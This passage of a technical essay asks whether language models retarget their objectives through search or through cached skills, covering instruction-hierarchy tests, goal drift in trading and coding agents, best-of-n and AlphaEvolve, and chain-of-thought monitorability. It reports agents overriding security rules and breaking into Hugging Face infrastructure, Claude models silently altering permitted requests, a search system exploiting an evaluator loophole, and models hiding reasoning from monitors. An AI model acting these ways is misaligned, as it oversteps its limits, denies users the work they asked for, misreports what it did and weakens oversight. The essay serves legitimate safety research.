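The strong models did worse with constraints on the whole document, although those tasks had only about a tenth as many constraints. This may be because a model can satisfy a local constraint while it writes the section, whereas a constraint on the whole document can depend on text the model hasn't written yet. Looking ahead would help with such constraints. The small model, GPT-5 nano, shows the opposite pattern, so this explanation is at best incomplete. The scores are also approximate because another language model judged some of the constraints, and it agreed only moderately well with human annotators (an F1 score of 0.73).

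All these tests cover instructions where the response shows whether the model complied. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that the response may not show this for an instruction such as "read each file individually", so a model could ignore it and still produce an acceptable answer.

### Changing the objective during a conversation

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 user messages each. They took constraints, such as a ban on pronouns, from real chats and varied when the simulated user introduced them. They tested ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

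When the user replaced the current constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to the high level of the first message. The models therefore switched to a new objective easily but had more trouble keeping to it, and accuracy usually fell faster after a replacement than at the start of the conversation. With one constraint that never changed, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first and last messages. It fell by 38% when the user gave three constraints at the start, and by 63% when the user added them one at a time. Gemini did best, but its accuracy also fell by 40% when constraints accumulated.

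Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that conversation length had no effect between four and ten user messages. Their conversations were shorter, and the models they tested wrote only the final response, after a strong model had written the earlier replies in advance. In the longer conversations, a model's own mistakes stayed in the text and could serve as bad examples for its later replies, and experiments with trading agents suggest that such examples matter.

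### Competing instructions

A model may receive conflicting instructions, as when a company's system prompt tells it to answer only in English and a user asks for French. Developers train models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the system prompt takes priority over the user's messages, and those take priority over tool outputs such as web search results.

In early 2025, *Control Illusion* found that models often failed to keep this order of priority even in simple conflicts over language or formatting. GPT-4o followed the higher-priority instruction 47.0% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20.3%, according to *The Compliance Gap*. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) ran a different and much larger test, *IH-Benchmark*, on 32 model configurations. On average, these followed the system prompt over the user in 84.6% of cases, and the user over a tool's output in 69.6%. Overall scores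 ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Some of the conflicts were indirect, such as when the system prompt forbade the word "example" and the user asked for a couple of examples.

During an evaluation in 2026, OpenAI agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some of the agents had mistaken messages from other agents for permission to override the security rules in their system prompts, according to Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*.

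Chen and colleagues tried to teach the hierarchy with artificial puzzles. In one, the system prompt $s$ instructs the model to enclose the user's message $u$ in tags, while $u$ instructs it to swap capital and small letters in $s$. If $T_s$ and $T_u$ are the two operations, the right answer is $T_s(u)$ and the wrong one is $T_u(s)$. The model has to use the system prompt as its objective and the user's message as data.

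The researchers trained two small models on 9,544 such pairs. On four existing tests of the hierarchy, they measured performance under conflict as a percentage of performance without it. This figure rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B. The gains extended to tool use and to languages other than English, though the training covered neither. The models apparently learned something fairly general about which text should set the objective.

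*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) looked for the outcome of such conflicts inside three models. Its probes identified the winning instruction with a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.97, where guessing would give 0.5. However, equally accurate probes pointed in different directions, so an accurate probe may not have found the representation the model uses.

Models don't always tell the user when instructions conflict. *ConInstruct* (2025) reports that an extra prompt could make them point out conflicts and ask for clarification, but it also made them ask when there was no conflict.

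### Drift during long tasks

An agent that works for hours without new instructions has to keep following its original ones. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agent then received news reports and emails from investors in favour of the opposite goal, profit, but no order to pursue it.

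The researchers scored drift by comparing each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure. If an agent put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, drift was between 0.25 and 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit. A more emphatic prompt, which told the agent to pursue only that goal, reduced drift significantly in every case.

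Changing goals was harder. In another version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes kept a few stocks it should have sold.

Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for the drift. To test whether distance from the original instruction caused it, they replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length, and the agents drifted much less in nearly all cases. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own past responses with random strings, and drift increased with the number of such responses. The agents therefore seem to have copied the pattern of their earlier behaviour, much as people in the two-step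 task tended to repeat their last choice. The evidence is only suggestive, since most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (2026), which set instructions directly against a contrary pattern in the prompt, also found that reasoning delays the switch from following the instructions to following the pattern but doesn't eliminate it.

The third explanation Arike and colleagues tested was that some agents are better at reminding themselves of the main goal while pursuing the temporary one. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record of the temporary phase than when it continued from its own. Sonnet's purchases showed some drift when it continued from GPT-4o mini's record. Most of these differences weren't statistically significant, and Sonnet still drifted much less than GPT-4o mini in both cases.

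Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model except GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, barely drifted from the goal over 30 steps under pressure. But when the newer models took over a portfolio and message history from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered.

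They also ran an unusually direct test of retargeting, in which an agent pursued profit for 15 steps before they edited its system prompt to make reducing emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason before acting.

The failures resemble habits, because the agents had the new goal in their input and still repeated the old behaviour. But the test was somewhat unfair, since the agent had a prompt to lower emissions and a long record of its own work for profit, with no message announcing the change. A user would normally mention a change of objective, and the models in SEQUOR adapted well when the user did.

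An instruction can also get lost when agents summarise their work or delegate it. In an example from *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026), a rule against deleting files outside one folder turns into an instruction to clean up irrelevant files. The next agent could follow that instruction and delete files that the original rule protected.

### Altered versions of familiar tasks

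A small change to a task should hurt a model that relies on a stored procedure for the usual version much more than it hurts a system that works out each answer afresh. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* with altered versions of 11 tasks, such as addition in base 9. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, because each column carries at nine instead of ten.

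GPT-4 did consistently and substantially worse on the altered versions of the tasks, though it still had some success. Wu and colleagues concluded that language models may have some abstract skill but often rely on narrow procedures that don't transfer. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

Later tests with other tasks found similar errors in stronger models. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) made small changes to well-known competition problems and puzzles, and both Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's o3 still used the standard solutions. In one case, the prompt stated explicitly that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, but the model treated this as a typo. *CircuChain* (2026) reports that highly capable models sometimes analyse electrical circuits with the usual sign conventions even when the prompt specifies different ones.

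The base 9 test changes the rules of arithmetic, but the objective is still to give the correct sum, so failing it is like failing to notice a new wall on the grid. A ban on bullet points changes the objective. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) reports that models often break such a ban, apparently because training has made bullet points a habit. This failure is closer to a stale policy, although the model could comply if it took the instruction into account.

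### What a prompt leaves in place

A prompt can set a task without replacing the dispositions the model acquired in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this with three coding agents. A rule in the system prompt favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, and comments in the code contained arguments for the opposite. Each agent then worked through 12 requests.

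GPT-5 mini at first followed a rule to skip a repeated login check for speed, but by the ninth request it was adding the check in every run. It was much less likely to break the opposite rule, which favoured security. Comments alone can't explain the difference, because both conditions included them. An agent's training also affects which way it drifts. Under pressure, Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from privacy, while GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved towards it.

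*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 current models on 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often each model weakened or altered the request without telling the user. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The next highest rates were 13.8% for Gemini 4 Neon and 12.4% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and the average for the 13 models from other developers was 5.8%.

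Most of the other models carried out the same requests, so the two Claude models were probably able to as well. They more likely failed because their training gave more weight to caution or to their own judgement of what the document should contain. When AlShikh challenged 65 of these changes, the Claude models acknowledged substituting their own judgement in 75.4% of cases. That is weak evidence about the cause, because a model's later explanation may not reflect how it produced the text.

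Some behaviour responds to a setting but not to a prompt. Anthropic lets developers choose an effort level, which affects how much Claude Fable 5.2 reasons before it answers. According to Claude Platform Docs' *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the model still deliberated at medium effort and above when told to answer directly. A prompt does change the length of replies, which the effort level barely affects.

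Developers train models to refuse certain dangerous requests, and they want this disposition to persist because any user could otherwise switch it off with a prompt. Shah's remark that prompts already retarget any chatbot is therefore right about tasks, but it applies only to behaviour that training has left open to instructions. A prompt might also fail to remove a harmful disposition if training had produced one.

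### A problem-solver or a store of skills

A language model might be a general problem-solver that works towards whatever objective the text describes, or it might be a large store of skills, with the text selecting which ones to use. A general problem-solver should do about as well with an unfamiliar objective as with a familiar one of equal difficulty, whereas a store of skills should do worse the less the objective resembles the model's training.

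Several results favour the view that language models rely on cached policies rather than runtime search. GPT-4 lost much of its skill when familiar tasks changed slightly. Models with nearly perfect scores on IFEval struggled with new types of constraint, and *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) concluded that most models overfit to a small set of constraints. Goldstein and colleagues found that training on a popular set of constraints barely improved performance on their own test. Models trained this way often satisfied the formal constraints at the expense of the task.

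Other results are hard to explain if models only store separate skills. Training on text-processing puzzles taught two small models to resist misleading instructions from tools. Adding task vectors together sometimes lets a model perform a new task. Models also satisfy some combinations of constraints that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, though less reliably than single constraints.

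A store of skills that can combine in new ways would fit most of this evidence. The more freely the skills combine, the less the store differs from a general problem-solver, so it is useful to measure how much performance drops on unfamiliar combinations. Tests on commercial models can't measure this cleanly, because outsiders don't know what the training data contained and an unusual task may simply be harder, as base 9 arithmetic is for most people. A cleaner experiment would train a model on known data that omits certain combinations of instructions, then compare its performance on those with its performance on equally difficult combinations it had practised.

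On either interpretation, language models are evidence against the simple version of the hypothesis. Their objectives change with every message, yet the first models to make this practical, in 2021 and 2022, had no explicit search procedure. Their developers relied on a goal-conditioned policy trained on such varied text that a new request usually resembled something in the training data.

Further computation when the model makes a decision can improve on that policy. When Xu and colleagues let Qwen3.5 27B reason before it answered, the share of tasks in which it met every constraint rose from 22.3% to 37.6%. The weights were the same in both conditions, so at least some of the failures without reasoning were not due to missing skills.

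## Language models that search before they answer

A language model can spend more computation on a request by reasoning before it answers. A simpler method, *best-of-n* sampling, requires no change to the model. A program has the model write $n$ answers to the same prompt, scores each one and returns the answer with the highest score. The scoring function might run code against a set of tests or be a network trained to predict human ratings. Either way, the objective is separate from the model, so users can replace it without changing the model.

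### How far selection can move a model

Picking the best of several answers changes how often each answer appears. Researchers measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely a returned answer has become. Let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer. Best-of-n returns that answer only if the other $n-1$ samples all score lower, which multiplies its probability by $n u^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the returned answers gives

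$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n$ = 16, this is 1.84 nats, so a returned answer is typically about six times as likely under best-of-16 as under the model alone.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound, because the calculation assumes that no two answers are tied. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the formula is close to the true divergence when $n$ is small compared with the number of possible answers, but can otherwise be far too high. For example, if a model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no", the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the program draws.

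| Samples | Bound on divergence | Share of the model's answers that the winner beats, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 98.5% |
| 256 | 4.55 nats | 99.6% |

The factor $n u^{n-1}$ is at most $n$. If the model writes an answer once in a million attempts, best-of-16 will therefore return it at most 16 times in a million, even if it is perfect for the new objective. This limit quantifies Rohin Shah's objection that a new way of comparing options helps little if all the options serve the old goal.

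### The cost of a new score

Developers can instead train the model's weights to produce answers that score highly. The tuned model generates one answer instead of the sixteen that best-of-16 needs, which saves 15 generations each time. If training takes as much computation as $T$ generations, the savings equal it after $T/15$ answers, ignoring the small amount of computation that scoring takes. With $T$ = 150,000, that is 10,000 answers.

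Suppose a shop scores replies to customers by how short they are, then decides that every reply should also mention the returns policy. With best-of-16, the shop edits the scoring function and the next reply reflects the change. It could also apply the new function to sixteen replies it had already stored. The tuned model would keep writing short replies that omit the policy until another training run, unless a prompt could change them. If each rule lasts for 1,000 replies, best-of-16 takes 16,000 generations per rule and tuning takes 151,000.

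Search can also approximate what tuning would have produced. Tuning usually aims for a high score with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best solution to that problem multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is its score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. *Soft* best-of-n draws $n$ answers and picks one at random with weights $e^{r/\lambda}$, much as the planner for the simulated dot weighted its candidate plans. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the divergence between the two distributions is at most

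$$\log\left(1 + \frac{v^2}{n}\right)$$

where $v$ is the standard deviation of $e^{r/\lambda}$ divided by its mean. If $v$ = 2, sixteen samples bring the search within 0.22 nats of the ideal tuned model. A stronger preference for high scores raises $v$, so the search then needs more samples.

### Several preferences at once

People often want several things from an answer, and they disagree about how much each matters. A program can score each quality separately and add up the scores with adjustable weights. Suppose a model writes three answers to a medical question:

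| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Accuracy only | Equal weights | Brevity counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | **9** | 11 | 15 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 7 | **13** | 25 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 3 | 12 | **30** |

Changing the weights changes which answer is chosen and requires no new samples. A model tuned for one set of weights would need retraining for another. A developer who expected the weights to vary could train one model that takes them as input, like the truck's network that took the prices of metal and glass.

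The program can also score an answer while the model is still writing it, which saves work on answers that start badly. Sixteen complete answers of 1,000 words each come to 16,000 words. If the program instead scores all sixteen after 100 words and continues only the best four, the total is 1,600 + 3,600 = 5,200 words.

But most scores apply to finished answers, so the program has to predict what score each partial answer will eventually get. That prediction is a value function, and it is specific to one score. If the score changes from accuracy to brevity, an estimate of future accuracy is little help. Scoring during generation is therefore harder to retarget than best-of-n, for the same reason that AlphaZero's search is harder to retarget than Dijkstra's algorithm.

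Weighted mixtures are an exception. If the program has stored estimates of the average accuracy and brevity of the model's own continuations, it can multiply each by any new weight and add the results. The total is exact if both estimates are, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. Successor features rely on the same fact and have the same weakness, since the estimates describe how the model would normally continue and leave out better continuations that it would rarely write.

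### AlphaEvolve and its evaluators

Best-of-n starts every answer from scratch. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for improving computer programs, builds each attempt on earlier ones. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, the user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. The system then repeats four steps:

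1. Select some earlier programs from a database, favouring good ones but keeping some variety.
2. Put them in a prompt with their scores and any advice from the user.
3. Have a language model propose changes to one of the programs.
4. Run the changed program, score it and store it in the database.

When the goal is to find the largest graph with some property, the evaluation function runs the program, checks that the graph it produces has the property, and returns the graph's size. A new problem needs a new evaluation function and starting program, but the language models and the rest of the system stay the same. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) likewise notes that AlphaEvolve searches without training on the target problem.

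Novikov and colleagues applied the system to more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of Strassen's 1969 method requires.

The programs that AlphaEvolve writes are often search programs themselves. Each gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score is the quality of what it finds. One slow call to a language model can then start a search that goes through millions of candidates quickly. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used this approach for most of the 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They found that early programs tended to make large improvements to poor solutions, while later ones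 specialised in small adjustments to good solutions. AlphaEvolve's general search had produced heuristics for one objective, and even for one stage of working on it.

Companies often run such searches to get the heuristics themselves. Google used AlphaEvolve to find a better rule for assigning jobs to computers in its data centres, and the rule now runs without a language model. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports later results, including a method that improved routing efficiency by 10.4% for a logistics company and new storage rules that cut unnecessary writing in one of Google's databases by 20%. These objectives last for months or years, so a search that takes a lot of computation can be worthwhile if it produces a cached policy that takes little computation to run. Google has offered AlphaEvolve for sale to all its cloud customers since July 2026, according to *AlphaEvolve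 on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

### Getting the new objective right

The search can use a new evaluation function immediately, but somebody has to write it first. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours or less. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) needed many months of trial and error to find the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Much of the difference is probably because Georgiev's group included experienced users and worked on precisely defined problems.

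A small mistake in the scoring function can ruin the result, and more search makes this more likely. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three systems similar to AlphaEvolve, running each 40 times for 200 rounds on each of five tasks. In one task, a program had to put 100 database transactions in an order that finished quickly. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice but didn't check that all of them appeared. In 2 of its 40 runs, a system called AdaEvolve found a program that scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99. Its score of 21,277 was more than four times any earlier result. A single run scored 4,766 on average, and a researcher who ran the system only once would probably have missed the loophole.

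This resembles a robot's planner finding a plan that only looks good because its world model is wrong, except that here the prediction was accurate and the objective was wrong. One remedy is a stricter evaluator. In later DeepMind work, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush combined teams of agents with computer-checked proofs (*Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, 2026). Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026) reports that the agents used Gemini 4 and proved their algorithms correct in the proof checker Lean. A proof can rule out an algorithm that gives the wrong output, but people still have to specify the right output.

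The search settings also need adjusting to the objective. Oved and colleagues compared ways of dividing 800 proposals between separate runs and rounds within a run. On a task about scheduling requests to language models, one system did best with 4 runs of 196 rounds, and another with 36 runs of 22 rounds. They found no way to predict the best division without trying many divisions.

Search results also depend on the advice given to the language model. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for small sets of points with a certain geometric property. It did much better once they gave it information about how small a set was possible, although the evaluation function was the same. The system can immediately score any answer under a new objective, but the language model still needs relevant knowledge to propose good answers.

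### Training the weights for a single problem

AlphaEvolve leaves its language models unchanged during a search, so they learn from earlier attempts only through the prompt. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train the model on its own attempts while it works on one problem. In each of 50 rounds, their method, TTT-Discover, generates 512 attempts, scores them and adjusts the model's weights. The training rule strongly favours the highest-scoring attempts, because the user needs one excellent solution rather than a good average. A run of 25,600 attempts costs about $500 with an open model, gpt-oss-120b.

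| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| Matrix program on an A100 chip (lower is better) | 4,531 μs | none | 2,198 μs |
| Programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | none | 0.71 |

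AlphaEvolve produced the earlier AI result on the first problem. The contest result beats the best human result by only about 0.01%, while the matrix program is twice as fast as the human one.

These results are consistent with the break-even formula, even though the trained weights are useful for only one problem and the user needs only one answer. The search makes 25,600 decisions about what to try next, all with the same objective, so a cache can save more compute than it takes to build, even within a single search. In the formula, $N$ should count every decision that serves the objective, including those the system makes during the search.

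### Reasoning as a learned search procedure

People designed the search loop in all the methods above, but a reasoning model learns much of its own. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), developers commonly fine-tune a model on long examples of written reasoning, then train it using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes the whole text more likely if the answer was right. Trying another approach or checking a result becomes more common if it leads to correct answers, so nobody has to program when the model should do either.

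Suppose a user asks a language model for two whole numbers that add to 13 and have a product of 36. The model might write that 3 and 10 give 30, which is too low, 5 and 8 give 40, which is too high, and 4 and 9 give 36. This text contains options, their results and a comparison with the objective, so it is runtime search by the definition used for robots and chess programs. If the user had asked for a product of 30, the same procedure would have stopped at 3 and 10.

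The model's fixed weights still determine which option it tries next and when it stops, so written reasoning combines search with cached knowledge about how to search. The model can read a new objective as easily as an old one, but it may search badly for ways to meet it.

Evidence on how far the skill transfers is mixed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* cites Huan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over to other fields better than fine-tuning on examples did. It also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found uneven transfer and concluded that rarer tasks needed their own training data. Transfer was also poor in the reasoning models that treated altered puzzles as the familiar versions. Training also depends on answers that a program can check, which many real tasks don't have, so a model's search may be weakest for objectives that are hard to score, such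 as giving tactful advice.

### Better models or more attempts

A developer can get the same result by training a better model or by giving a weaker model more time. Jones measured this trade-off in Hex, but for language models it varies with the problem. On one problem about the overlap of a function with shifted copies of itself, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one to reach the same result. The expensive model cost roughly 15 times as much per word of input and 30 times as much per word of output, so using the cheap model cost about a seventh to a fifteenth as much. Beating the published record took only a few dollars. On the harder geometric problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

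More attempts are a good substitute for training when the weaker model has a reasonable chance of producing the answer. They fail otherwise, probably because best-of-n sampling can raise an answer's probability by at most a factor of $n$. Methods that build on earlier attempts can get further, but only if the model makes useful improvements along the way. FunSearch used millions of samples from small models, while its successor, AlphaEvolve, needs thousands from larger ones, although its prompts and other parts have also improved.

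The choice between using a larger model and spending more computation on each answer also affects how easily people can monitor a model for misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* varied both and found that longer written reasoning is typically easier to monitor. A small model given more time to write may therefore leave more evidence of any misbehaviour than a large model that answers quickly.

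### Moving the results of search back into the weights

Developers can also train a model on the results of a search, as AlphaZero does with its visit counts, so that the model no longer has to search. With best-of-16, they would collect the winning answers to many prompts and fine-tune the model on them. If the copy were perfect, one sample from the new model would be as good as the best of sixteen from the old one. Repeating the process would match the best of 16 × 16 = 256, because each of the sixteen new samples would already be as good as the best of sixteen old ones. Each decision would then need only one generation, but the scoring used to pick the winners would be fixed in the weights.

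A language model's training data affects how easily people can retarget it later. If the data includes complete reasoning, the model can learn the search procedure and apply it to a new request. Training only on final answers teaches the model to answer directly, which is faster but gives it less practice at working out what to do under a different objective.

A cache that takes much less computation stores a single direction in the network's activations. Some methods improve a model's activations separately for every question, and *Amortized Latent Steering*, by Egbuna, Gaur and colleagues, notes that techniques of this general kind can take 10 to 100 times as much computation as ordinary answering. Their method instead runs the model on sample problems and subtracts the average activations in failed attempts from the average in successful ones. If the failed attempts averaged (1, 3) and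 the successful ones (2, 1), the stored direction would be (1, −2). When the model later drifts from the pattern of successful attempts, the method pushes its activations in the stored direction.

On two sets of mathematics problems, using the stored direction was 2 to 5 times faster than the iterative methods and at least as accurate as ordinary written reasoning. The direction reflects what counted as success in the samples used to compute it. A new objective would require new samples of successes and failures, but computing an average from them takes far less work than retraining. Updating the direction is closer to a route planner's customization than to building a new map. The tests covered only mathematics, so they don't show how well a direction would work for very different tasks.

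### Solving problems without visible reasoning

Ordinary improvements in training can also make written steps unnecessary. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier had solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

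That is almost three doublings, much faster than the roughly yearly doubling that Redwood Research measured. The two teams used different tasks, so their figures in minutes aren't directly comparable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that some of the properties are weakening faster than they expected.

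OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without written steps when their base model has a lower *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next word. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The main aim of the first stage of training is to lower perplexity, so developers will keep improving models' ability to reason without written steps even if they don't intend to. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence and also finds a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability.

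Wang and colleagues found that some changes to a network's design help as well. draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, meaning it runs the same layers several times before it produces a word. If so, it could be using the loops to compare options internally or just to apply stored methods. Researchers with access to the model could vary the number of loops, much as Guez and colleagues gave their Sokoban network extra time. They could also check whether more loops help more with unfamiliar objectives, where stored methods should be less useful.

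The written text is also becoming a less reliable record of the search. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out of their reasoning content they were told to omit, but they still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase this ability. The same methods train models to reason and move the results of search into their weights. When a model compares options in writing, a person can check which objective it appears to use. If the model makes the comparison inside the network, or no longer needs to make it, the person must rely on the model's actions or on interpretability methods that researchers have tried on much smaller game-playing networks.
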